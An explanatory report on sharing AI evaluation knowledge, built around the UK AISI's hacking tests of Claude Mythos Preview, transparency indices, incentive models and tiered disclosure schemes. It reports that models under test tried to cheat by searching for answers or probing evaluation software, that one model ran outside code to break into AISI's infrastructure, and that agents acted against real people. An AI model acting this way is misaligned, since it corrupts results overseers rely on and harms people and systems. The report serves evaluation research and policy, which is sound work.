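# How governments, companies and researchers share knowledge and build capacity for AI testing

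## What information AI testing needs and who holds it

AI evaluation, or AI testing, means measuring what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies test their own models before release. Governments, universities and specialist firms test them too, but rarely with the same resources. Different organisations usually have the model, the test questions, the computing power and the experienced staff, so what a tester can find out depends a good deal on what others will share.

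In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, took up this problem at its AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the organisers of the Open Dialogue on Trustworthy AI Testing workshop split the audience into three groups. The capacity-building group complained of confusing terminology that differs between regions, a gap between tests of particular uses and real-world conditions, and limited and unequal access to models. It also found that institutions' ability to test varies widely, with emerging economies worst placed. The standards group wanted work on test environments, data requirements and reproducibility, and proposed technical reports to map existing standards.

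The group on institutional frameworks found that strategic "information-sharing, knowledge-building, and co-production mechanisms are currently inadequate". It suggested dividing roles among international organisations to avoid duplicating work, and creating coordination frameworks with feedback loops. ITU reported that participants agreed to continue their discussions.

This is thin evidence for such a sweeping judgement. The two-page workshop summary gives no measurements, so a reader cannot tell how far short the mechanisms fall, and it defines none of the three. *Building trustworthy AI together* (2025), a blog post from the IT company Cognizant, gives the recollections of Amir Banifatemi, who took part. It lists the OECD, the Oxford Martin School and UC Berkeley among the bodies represented, and agrees with the official summary that many regions lack the tools to test AI and that standards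 vary widely. Both accounts come from the same workshop, though, and checking the complaint requires looking at what a test needs.

### The organisations involved

A developer is the company or laboratory that builds the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It controls the model and knows most about how it was made. National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can get help from other parts of government, including cyber defence. A third-party evaluator, such as the American non-profit METR, tests models that it neither built nor uses. Academic researchers bring methods and independent scrutiny but usually have less computing power. Organisations that deploy AI, such as hospitals and banks, seldom test for dangerous abilities, but they see how a system behaves among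 real users and the consequences of its mistakes.

Several national institutes coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK became coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025) pointed out the removal of the word "safety" in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*.

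### One hacking test, from question to report

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested how well it could hack. AISI described the testing publicly in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the members of the Network agree evaluators should settle what they are testing for before they design anything. AISI wanted to find out whether the model could carry out an attack by itself, from the first foothold to control of a network. Framing that question usefully requires knowing how real attacks unfold, and security agencies and security firms hold most of that knowledge.

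AISI then needed **access to the model**. Only the developer can grant access to a model kept on its own servers, and the type of access affects the test results. AISI runs its cyber tests with the open internet available and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). A tester with an ordinary customer account would run into those filters, so a low score might reflect the filters more than the model's skill. Testers don't depend on the developer for access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and AISI has run such models through its attack simulations as well.

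AISI's side supplied the **test items**. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. The harder items were cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that experts build with vulnerabilities. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI calls the corporate range "The Last Ones" and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The people who build such items have a reason to guard them, because a model can score well without the skill if its training data included the solutions, a problem testers call contamination.

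Testers also need **technical details** about the model, beginning with its version, because a result is hard to use without it. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model), which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. Better evidence of a real change is that the newer checkpoint also finished the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Testers also need to know how the model reasons before it acts, and whether they can see all of that reasoning. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because the institute lacked full access to their reasoning. Developers hold this information, and outside testers get only what developers choose or agree to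 share.

**Elicitation methods** are the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. One of the settings is simply how long the model may keep working. Testers count this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AISI allowed up to 100 million of them per attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Across seven models, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found a log-linear relation between computing effort and performance, which one can write as

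$$s \approx a + b\log C$$

where *s* is the number of steps completed, *C* is the computing effort spent during the attempt, and *a* and *b* differ from model to model. Each tenfold increase in effort buys roughly the same number of extra steps. Two institutes could therefore test the same model on the same range, one with a tenth of the other's budget, and report different abilities without either having made a mistake. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical settings in the field allow. Practised testers and developers know such things. A newcomer who copies last year's settings may miss much of what a model can do.

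A test produces **raw transcripts**, the full record of what the model wrote and did. A score is not safe to use until someone has read them, because an answer the model looked up scores the same as one it worked out. Every model in AISI's cheating study sometimes tried to break the rules of its cyber tasks, for example by searching the internet for a solution or probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI reads transcripts by hand and also uses a second AI model as an automated monitor. It states that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. Outsiders mostly can't check such claims, because whoever ran the test keeps the transcripts.

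The **results** are the easiest part to share. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, a level at which no model had completed any task before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step range "The Last Ones", and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures need to be shared with their caveats. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. The model failed on "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure does not show that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

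Testers learn a lot from past failures, but outsiders seldom hear of them. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve. The model under test responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and then discovered that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. AISI published accounts of both episodes, which any institute building its own range would want to read before it starts. But outsiders learn of a failure only if the team involved discloses it, and commercial, security and legal concerns can discourage disclosure.

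No single party had everything the test required. Anthropic had the model and knowledge of how it worked; AISI had the ranges, experience running them, and the transcripts; and everyone else had only the published account.

### Sharing, building and co-producing

The workshop's three undefined mechanisms correspond to different ways of dealing with this division.

*Information sharing* means passing on something that already exists, such as a result, a dataset or an incident report. For example, when AISI published the Mythos Preview scores, recipients learned what it had found, but the test did not change.

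*Knowledge-building* turns separate results and experience into methods, tools and records that others can reuse. The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers defining an objective, choosing benchmarks, keeping evaluations comparable, refining elicitation, and running and logging tests.

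*Co-production* is more demanding because people with different knowledge and resources jointly set the question, design the test and interpret the evidence. A possible example is the study of data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data) that AISI carried out with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute and announced in October 2025. The study brought together a government tester, a developer and a research institute, but whether it counts as co-production depends on who made the decisions. If one partner set the question and the others only lent data or computers, it would be ordinary collaboration.

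### Where co-production comes from

The term "coproduction" comes from the study of public services. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues at Indiana University developed it in the late 1970s, after their research on American police found no case in which a large, centralised department served neighbourhoods better than smaller ones did. They noticed that police depend on residents to report what they see, and that teachers depend on pupils to study. *Crossing the Great Divide* (Ostrom, 1996) defines coproduction as the process in which people who are not "in" the same organisation contribute the inputs to a good or service.

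Her main success story is about sewers in Brazilian cities in the 1980s. The engineer José Carlos de Melo proposed replacing part of the usual network of large pipes under the streets with small feeder lines through yards and pavements, at about a quarter of the cost for that section. Residents chose the route, negotiated rights of way with their neighbours, and helped dig and maintain the lines, while public agencies built the large trunk lines and the treatment plants. The systems reached more than 75,000 connections serving 370,000 people. Some worked badly, often because the agency built shoddy trunk lines after the residents had done their part.

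Ostrom explained the difference between promising and unpromising cases with production curves. Let *A* be the agency's input and *C* the citizens'. If the inputs are substitutes, output behaves like

$$Q = \alpha A + \beta C$$

and whoever is cheaper should do the whole job. If they are complements, output behaves more like

$$Q = A^{\alpha}C^{\beta}$$

which is zero when either side contributes nothing. (The formulas are one simple way to write what she drew.) Only complements leave room for the two sides to achieve more together. Her other conditions were that both parties are legally free to act, that each can credibly commit to doing its share, and that both have some incentive to do it.

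The hacking test meets the condition about complements fairly well, since AISI's ranges are useless without a model to run on them and Anthropic did not have those ranges. The incentives are more of a problem. Unlike the Brazilian residents, who wanted the sewer, a developer may not want the test's finding, and if it helps design a test of its own product, it could make the test easier to pass. Ostrom thought coproduction was inefficient when one side's input interferes with the other's.

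Environmental researchers later applied the word "co-production" to knowledge. In *Four principles for practising and evaluating co-production*, Norström, Cvitanovic and colleagues (2020) drew on 36 researchers and practitioners to describe it as a repeated, collaborative process that combines different kinds of expertise to produce knowledge for a particular context. They argued that it works best when it starts from the local situation, recognises several perspectives, has clear shared goals and keeps participants in frequent contact. They also stressed the work that comes before any research, such as building trust and bringing tensions into the open. The principles are advice from experienced people, illustrated with cases from Colombia, Papua New Guinea and Canada. Norström and colleagues said that the field lacked frameworks for judging whether co-production succeeds, so the principles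 are more useful to AI testers as a checklist than as proof that joint work produces better tests.

### Why a report does not create capacity

Institutional capacity is an organisation's lasting ability to choose, run, interpret and repeat tests. Suppose a financial regulator in a country without an AI institute receives the Mythos Preview results and wants to know whether the model threatens local payment systems. The report gives the model's success rate on someone else's network. To find out about local systems, the regulator would need access to the model, a simulation that resembles those systems, and people who can read a transcript and recognise a false success. It would also have to pay for up to a billion tokens to make ten attempts at AISI's limit. For the next checkpoint, it would have to repeat much of this work or wait for another report.

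Ostrom saw a simpler version of the problem in Nigeria, where her team found crates of schoolbooks in the office of a local education authority. The government had supplied the books, but nobody made it a priority to get them to the schools. She was also sceptical that training public officials would help, and wrote that earlier efforts had often disappointed. Training helps little if officials lack the authority, budget or partners to use it.

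Not every institution needs the full capacity to test AI. A company that reads AISI's findings can follow its advice to install security updates and tighten access controls without running its own tests. France's national AI institute, INESIA, recommends that institutes testing on a small budget first identify which decision the test should inform and what result would change it, then run a light version to see whether there is anything to pursue. Even this approach requires staff who can choose the question and interpret the result.

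## Why evaluation information is not shared

Even a light test takes less work if the institute running it can reuse another tester's prompts and settings and learn from its mistakes. Developers and the few institutes that test often already have most of this material. Researchers who looked at what developers published in 2025 and 2026 found many scores but very little that would let an outsider check or repeat them.

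### What developers publish about their tests

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators that run from training data to whistleblower policies. Seven companies wrote their own disclosure reports. For the other six, Anthropic and xAI among them, the researchers pieced a report together from public documents, with an AI agent helping in the search. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and each company could then dispute its marks. The average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The indicators on testing, for each company's main model as of May 2025, came out like this:

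| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Names of the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |
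| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

These models are old, and some of the companies may publish more today. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues added 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. There were still individual lapses. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Google was so late with the model card (the document that describes a model and its test results) for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took an interest, because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

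A second study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), looked only at social impacts, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the sampling. The researchers found outside sources by searching for evaluations of each topic, so outsiders who had tested nothing were left out, while developers who had published nothing on a topic scored zero. Changes within single companies are better evidence. Meta gave detailed bias results for its OPT model and the first two Llama models, but only vague mentions for its most recent release.

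Companies' written safety commitments are also limited. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may test more than it has promised to.

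### Rivalry and reputation

Capability scores help developers sell a model, but a bad result on a risk test can lose them customers, even if rival models are worse. Customers cannot make the comparison if other companies never ran similar tests or never published the results, so the first developer to publish honest figures may appear to have the most dangerous model.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at commercial and non-profit developers, several of whom described this sort of calculation. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but it is consistent with the table, where three times as many companies published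 capability results as published risk results.

Rivals can also use the details. They can learn where to win customers from the tasks a model fails, and a good elicitation method might improve their own products.

Customers sometimes push companies to share more. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggested that a business that builds on a model takes on its risks, and so wants to see evidence before it buys. Amazon, which they also classed as business-focused, scored only 39, so customer demand isn't enough by itself. One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies serving businesses, even though the top three scorers mainly do that.

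### Legal risk

A published risk test is a written record that the developer knew about a problem, and it may help the case of someone who is later harmed and sues. Wan and colleagues suggested this as one reason companies report risks less than capabilities, but they did not test it. Similarly, a developer facing a copyright suit for training on pirated books has good reason not to describe its training data. Without some description, outsiders cannot tell whether the data included the test questions.

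In the United States and the European Union, a trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that gives its test prompts to an institute will therefore want a confidentiality agreement, and the institute then can't pass the prompts to its partners abroad. Under the transparency index, a company could generally earn a point by explaining that such an agreement prevented it from disclosing the information.

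Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another about prices, costs and future products. A test result for an unreleased model reveals something about a future product, and if several companies then delay their releases, outsiders may struggle to tell whether they are being cautious or colluding. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against exchanging safety findings, even though doing so is not in itself illegal. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored close together in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues considered whether the forum coordinates its members' disclosures but knew of no evidence that it does.

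Developers' terms of service are often the main obstacle for independent researchers. Many developers prohibit attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which researchers must do to test them. A researcher who publishes a weakness may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Some developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against research done in good faith, and the transparency index has an indicator for whether a company states its policy on this.

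It is hard to say how much evaluation information goes unshared because of the law. Companies seldom publish their legal advice, and a company with other reasons for withholding information can easily say that its lawyers won't allow it to share.

### Misuse and national security

To find out whether a model can help with an attack, testers develop prompts and tools that get it to try, and these will also work for an attacker. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) makes this point about elicitation methods and adds that leaked results can do harm even without the methods, because they show malicious or competing groups which lines of work are promising. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak to a rival state could narrow the sharing country's lead.

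Information about safeguards can likewise be used for good or harm. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, points out that a model card describing a model's protections lets responsible users choose a well-protected model but also lets offenders find a badly protected one. It also notes that developers can still release models without protections, and disclosure then warns people about the weak model but does not remove it.

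Security is a good reason to withhold some details, but companies can invoke it too broadly. In the transparency index, 8 of the 13 companies gave enough detail about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that indicator. They included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as their reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

### Contamination

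Most information survives being passed on, but test questions wear out once models have trained on them. Suppose a model can really solve a fraction *p* of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random fraction *c* of them. Its expected score is

$$s = c + (1-c)\,p$$

A hypothetical model that has memorised the answers to 30% of a test's questions and can solve 40% of the rest will score 58%. It will rank above a better model that has memorised nothing and can solve 50% of the questions.

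Some testers keep their best questions private so that models can't be trained on them, but then other institutes can't reuse the questions or check their quality. Comparing the questions with the training data would show how much of a test a model has already seen. To do this, either the tester would have to share its questions or the developer would have to share its data, and both want to protect what they have. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed the overlap, even for tests they chose themselves.

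### Incompatible terms, formats and protocols

Some published results are of little use because they omit the settings needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. It checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with basic settings such as the prompt template, the maximum answer length and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, developers had filled in 0.0% of these fields and outside parties 16.6%. Some fields may have been lost when people copied results into shared databases, so the figures are a better measure of the public record than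 of what evaluators recorded privately.

Missing settings would matter less if several testers had measured the same thing, but 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences could come from method rather than mistakes, since AISI's cyber tests showed that the computing budget alone can change a score. Without the settings, readers can't tell which.

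Inconsistent names also cause trouble. One source may list a model as "gpt-4", another as "gpt-4-0613" and a third as "OpenAI GPT-4", and a computer will treat these as three models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers post models. It found 947 different section names, with information about usage alone appearing under 97 labels. These counts give a rough measure of the confusing terminology that participants in the ITU workshop had complained about.

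Evaluation information can go unshared without secrecy or bad faith, because developers use formats that suit themselves, and converting them takes staff time that mostly benefits other people. Earlier forms and checklists meant to fix this asked evaluators to enter everything by hand, and few did.

### The free-rider problem

The same difficulty arises with test methods, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that ten institutes can each develop and publish a method. Doing so costs an institute 5. The method is worth 1 to its publisher and 2 to each of the other nine. The total net gain from one publication is

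$$1 + 9 \times 2 - 5 = 14$$

but the publisher gets only 1 for its 5 and loses 4. An institute that looks only at its own balance will not publish. If all ten reason this way they all get nothing, although each would have gained 14 if everyone had published, since it would also have received nine methods worth 2 each.

Repetition can rescue the arrangement. Suppose that all ten publish in every round and permanently stop sharing with anyone who fails to. Let *δ* be the chance that another round follows. An institute that keeps publishing expects 14 a round. One that stops collects 18 from the others, once, and nothing afterwards. Sharing is stable if

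$$\frac{14}{1-\delta} \ge 18, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{4}{18} \approx 0.22$$

This condition is easy to meet, but it rests on the generous assumptions that all the methods are equally valuable, every institute can use them, sharing does the sharer no harm, and institutes care about future gains as much as present ones. It also assumes that everyone sees at once who has failed to contribute. If a defector can collect for two rounds before the others notice, the required chance rises to the square root of 4/18, or about 0.47. The group must also be able to cut the defector off, which it can do when methods circulate privately. When methods are on a public website, anyone can read them, so the only punishment left is for everybody to stop publishing, and that threat is hard to believe.

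The number of institutes that can contribute makes a large difference. If only *m* of them can produce methods, a contributor gains 2*m* − 6 a round, and a defector takes 2(*m* − 1) once. The required chance of another round is then

$$\delta \ge \frac{2}{m-1}$$

With four producers it is already 0.67, and with three they only break even. A single producer loses 4 every round, and reciprocity can't help because the other nine have no methods to withhold from it. Those nine gain 18 in total, so a fee of 0.5 from each would cover the loss. The international network of AI institutes is probably closer to the cases with few producers than to the case with ten. According to Thurnherr, the UK and US institutes had more direct access to information from leading developers than the rest, and the UK institute was comparatively experienced.

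### What the economics of computer security adds

Economists studied a similar problem after the US government encouraged companies to form centres for sharing information about computer attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Firm *i* picks its spending *x<sub>i</sub>* to minimise

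$$P_i(x_i,\ \theta_j x_j)\,L_i + x_i$$

where *L<sub>i</sub>* is its loss from a breach, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of one, and *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the fraction of its security information that the other firm shares. If some outside body enforces sharing, both firms' total expected costs fall. Their security may go up or down, because each of them also cuts its own spending.

Without enforcement the arrangement falls apart. Take the simplest version of the model, in which shared work from the partner replaces an equal amount of one's own, and suppose that each firm alone would spend 10. If each shares half, their formula gives spending of 6.67 apiece for the same protection as before. If firm 1 now stops sharing, firm 2 has to go back to spending 10. Half of the benefit still reaches firm 1, which needs to spend only 5. Gordon and colleagues concluded that when firms choose for themselves,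 the only equilibrium is for neither to share. (The inequality printed in that proposition has its sign the wrong way round, but the terms in the proof multiply out to the result that they state in words.)

The model behind this result assumes that the firms are not rivals, so neither gains when the other suffers a breach. As evidence, the paper cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an information-sharing centre. These figures are equally consistent with free-riding and embarrassment.

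Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, put the rivalry back in. Their two firms first choose security spending *t* and a level of sharing *s* between 0 and 1, and then compete on price. These choices shift the demand for firm *i*'s product by

$$B_i = t_i - \beta t_j + d\,t_j s_j - g(s_i, s_j)$$

*β* is the business a firm loses when its rival invests in security, and *d* is the spillover, the extra confidence customers gain in firm *i* when its rival shares. The last term, *g*, is the cost of leaks, which rises with a firm's own sharing and falls with its rival's.

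The firms share some information if *d* is positive and none if it is negative. When *d* is positive, they share more if their products are close substitutes, though one would expect the opposite from the usual discussion of competitive pressure. When one firm shares, demand for its rival's product can rise. The rival then raises its price, and the first firm can charge more too. This easing of price competition is more valuable when the products are closer substitutes. Competition authorities also take an interest in this sort of effect.

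For AI developers, the sign of *d* is unknown. Pooled test results might reassure customers about every company in the pool, or one company's alarming result might put customers off all of them. In the second case, the model predicts that companies won't share. Both papers derive their results from assumptions about firms, so they can explain why developers might not share but can't show that developers actually behave this way. The comparison also omits the public, which gets much of the benefit of AI testing. Gordon and colleagues left benefits to outsiders out of their calculation, and including them would make the shortfall in sharing larger.

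### When withholding is justified

The best argument for withholding information is that an institute often depends on developers' goodwill for access. Thurnherr argued that if the UK or US institute shares a company's information too widely, and has no legal power to demand more, the company may stop providing it. Releasing one report to the public could therefore prevent later tests. Gal-Or and Ghose recount a precedent from computer security. In 2003 Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a US reporting centre, of passing details of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors, and broke off relations with it.

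An institute also can't take back a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model once the method is published, but if it waits, it can still publish later. Keeping test questions private keeps them useful for measuring models. Thurnherr even saw some value in duplicated work, because institutes that share everything may come to rely on the same methods and repeat the same mistakes. She argued all this from incentives and did not measure how often such harms occur, but even if they are rare, one bad leak could outweigh many useful exchanges.

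The case for secrecy covers fairly few items, however: dangerous prompts, details of unrepaired weaknesses, results for unreleased models, and live test questions. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing the temperature setting used in a mathematics test or who carried out a risk evaluation, yet developers often leave those out too. IBM's near-perfect score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. But IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost only $10 million to build, and a company with more capable models has more to be careful about.

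### What money can fix

Payments work best for covering the cost of producing and tidying information. A grant can pay an institute to document a method, convert old records or write new questions to replace leaked ones. In the worked example, any payment above 4 makes publication worthwhile for the only producer, and the total gain of 14 is more than enough to fund such a payment. Someone still has to collect the money, because each of the nine would prefer that the other eight pay.

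Concerns about reputation and liability are harder to resolve with money. A funder would have to compensate a developer for lost customers and possible lawsuits, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate both. Gordon and colleagues designed a scheme of charges and subsidies that makes each firm bear the losses it causes others by not sharing information, but the organiser has to know every firm's potential losses and how its spending affects its risk of a breach. A law that requires all developers to report the same tests is simpler, and it removes the disadvantage of disclosing bad results first because customers can compare them with other developers' results. Law can also protect researchers who break terms of service in good faith, and regulators can say in advance which exchanges of information between rivals are acceptable.

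Owners of hazardous methods and unreleased results worry about what a recipient will do with them, even when the law requires them to share. An institute can pay for confidentiality agreements and secure computers, which help, but it also needs a record of keeping secrets, which a new institute doesn't have. Similarly, a government can pay experts to write new private test questions, but two institutes can use them together only if each trusts the other not to leak them.

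## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

An evaluator that can't trust every reader with a full test report can give different readers different parts of it, a practice known as tiered disclosure. For example, the evaluator might publish the score, send the method to a few vetted bodies, and tell only the developer how to get past the model's safeguards.

In an invented example, a national AI institute tests an unreleased model on 100 private questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and the model gets 83 right. The testers reached that score using prompts and search tools they had developed themselves. They also found a wording that makes the model ignore its safety training.

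### How an evaluator sorts the details

The institute first considers who will use the report. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute in July 2026, distinguishes between the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the system's developers or owners. In the invented case, the public wants to know whether the model is dangerous, other institutes may want to repeat the test, and the developer needs to repair a safeguard.

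The institute then asks how much each detail would help these readers and how much it would help an attacker. The number of questions helps everyone interpret the score and does not help an attacker. Only the developer and very few others can make good use of the wording that defeats the safeguards. Deciding who should receive the prompts and tools is harder, because they are useful to both other institutes and attackers.

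Each detail goes to the widest audience for which its usefulness outweighs its danger. That audience can widen later, because a prompt that stops working after a fix is much safer to publish.

Finally, the institute looks for something it can share in place of what it withholds. For hazardous questions, the Canadian institute recommends explaining how the testers created and validated them, and adding metadata (facts about the data, such as format and difficulty) and possibly synthetic examples, which imitate the real questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), shows what a redacted question could look like. The sample is a request for a laboratory protocol, with the pathogen, the trait to enhance and the steps of the answer blacked out. Readers can still see how much detail the task requires, and a note says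 the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty within the test.

Some details have no safe substitute. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show those to an independent third party, such as a national AI institute, and include that party's statement in its report. Readers still can't check the evidence, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone. The statement's value depends on the third party's skill and independence, and few institutions can judge a virology test.

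### Three schemes

The Canadian guidance covers all kinds of evaluations and tells evaluators to "maximize transparency" by default. They should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. They should consider withholding hazardous datasets, attack methods and questions that might end up in training data.

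The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, starts from the opposite default. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends sharing information more widely only with high confidence that this will neither help anyone cause harm nor draw attention to a dangerous possibility. Under these tiers, the public gets the research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Trusted networks also get in-depth methods and full threat models, which describe who might attack and how. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets stay with the few parties who need them. Eight of the 18 categories of information can change tier depending on the test results.

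Thurnherr considered only what the UK and US institutes should share with the rest of the Network. She asked whether a piece of information is proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes would share it by default. If either answer is clearly yes, they would withhold it from the Network, though perhaps not from a single trusted ally. They would decide less certain cases individually.

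Applied to the virology test, the schemes give roughly these answers:

| Detail | Canadian guidance | Frontier Model Forum | Thurnherr (sharing with the Network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, general method, limits | Public | Public | Share |
| Score, before the model's release | Public by default | Public, unless it reveals a serious danger | Withhold |
| Score, after release | Public | Public, unless it reveals a serious danger | Case by case |
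| Prompts and tools | Trusted actors; a general description for the public | Trusted networks at most | Case by case |
| The 100 questions | Vetted recipients who need them; metadata for the public | Private; one redacted example for the public | Case by case |
| Wording that defeats the safeguards | Developer and trusted government institutes | Developer and others who need it, until it is fixed or a set time passes | Withhold |

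The schemes differ most on whether to disclose the unreleased model's score. The Canadian guidance has no separate rule for models that are not yet on the market, so an institute that followed it literally would publish the score of 83. Thurnherr would not share it even with the other institutes, because it might leak and the developer might stop trusting the institute. Under the Forum's scheme, disclosure depends on what the score means. If it showed that the model could help someone make a weapon, the evaluators might publish only an overall risk level.

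They also disagree about whether secrets can safely be shared with the Network. The Canadian institute names the Network's members among the bodies that could receive methods for defeating safeguards. Thurnherr did not list such methods, but a leak would plainly help attackers, so under her test they should not be shared with the Network. If each of nine partners had a 2% chance of leaking the wording of a method, the chance that at least one would leak it is about 17%. The institute would have to weigh that risk against what each partner could do with the information, which for most may be very little.

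Some of these differences reflect who wrote the schemes. The Forum's members have commercial reasons for secrecy, and Thurnherr wrote about two institutes that depended on developers' cooperation. She expected her categories to need frequent revision and finer divisions. None of the schemes comes with evidence that institutions using it leak less information or make better decisions.

### What a score of 83 can show

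The Canadian institute and the Forum would both normally publish a test's score, but a score on its own is easy to misread. The Canadian guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, where the 95% confidence interval for the score is 74% to 89%.

Suppose that the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and that the model would get a fraction *p* of the whole pool right. Its score on *n* questions, written *p̂*, will usually miss *p* by a little. The statistician Edwin Wilson's method keeps every value of *p* that lies within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of the score:

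$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Solving this quadratic for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p̂* = 0.83 and *n* = 100, this is

$$\frac{0.8492 \pm 0.0761}{1.0384}$$

or 74.5% to 89.1%. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors, is less reliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. At 100 questions, the familiar 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's came close to the intended rate.

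Now suppose that a rival model scores 87. Its own interval runs from 79.0% to 92.2%. If the two models answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{100} + \frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{100}} \approx 0.050$$

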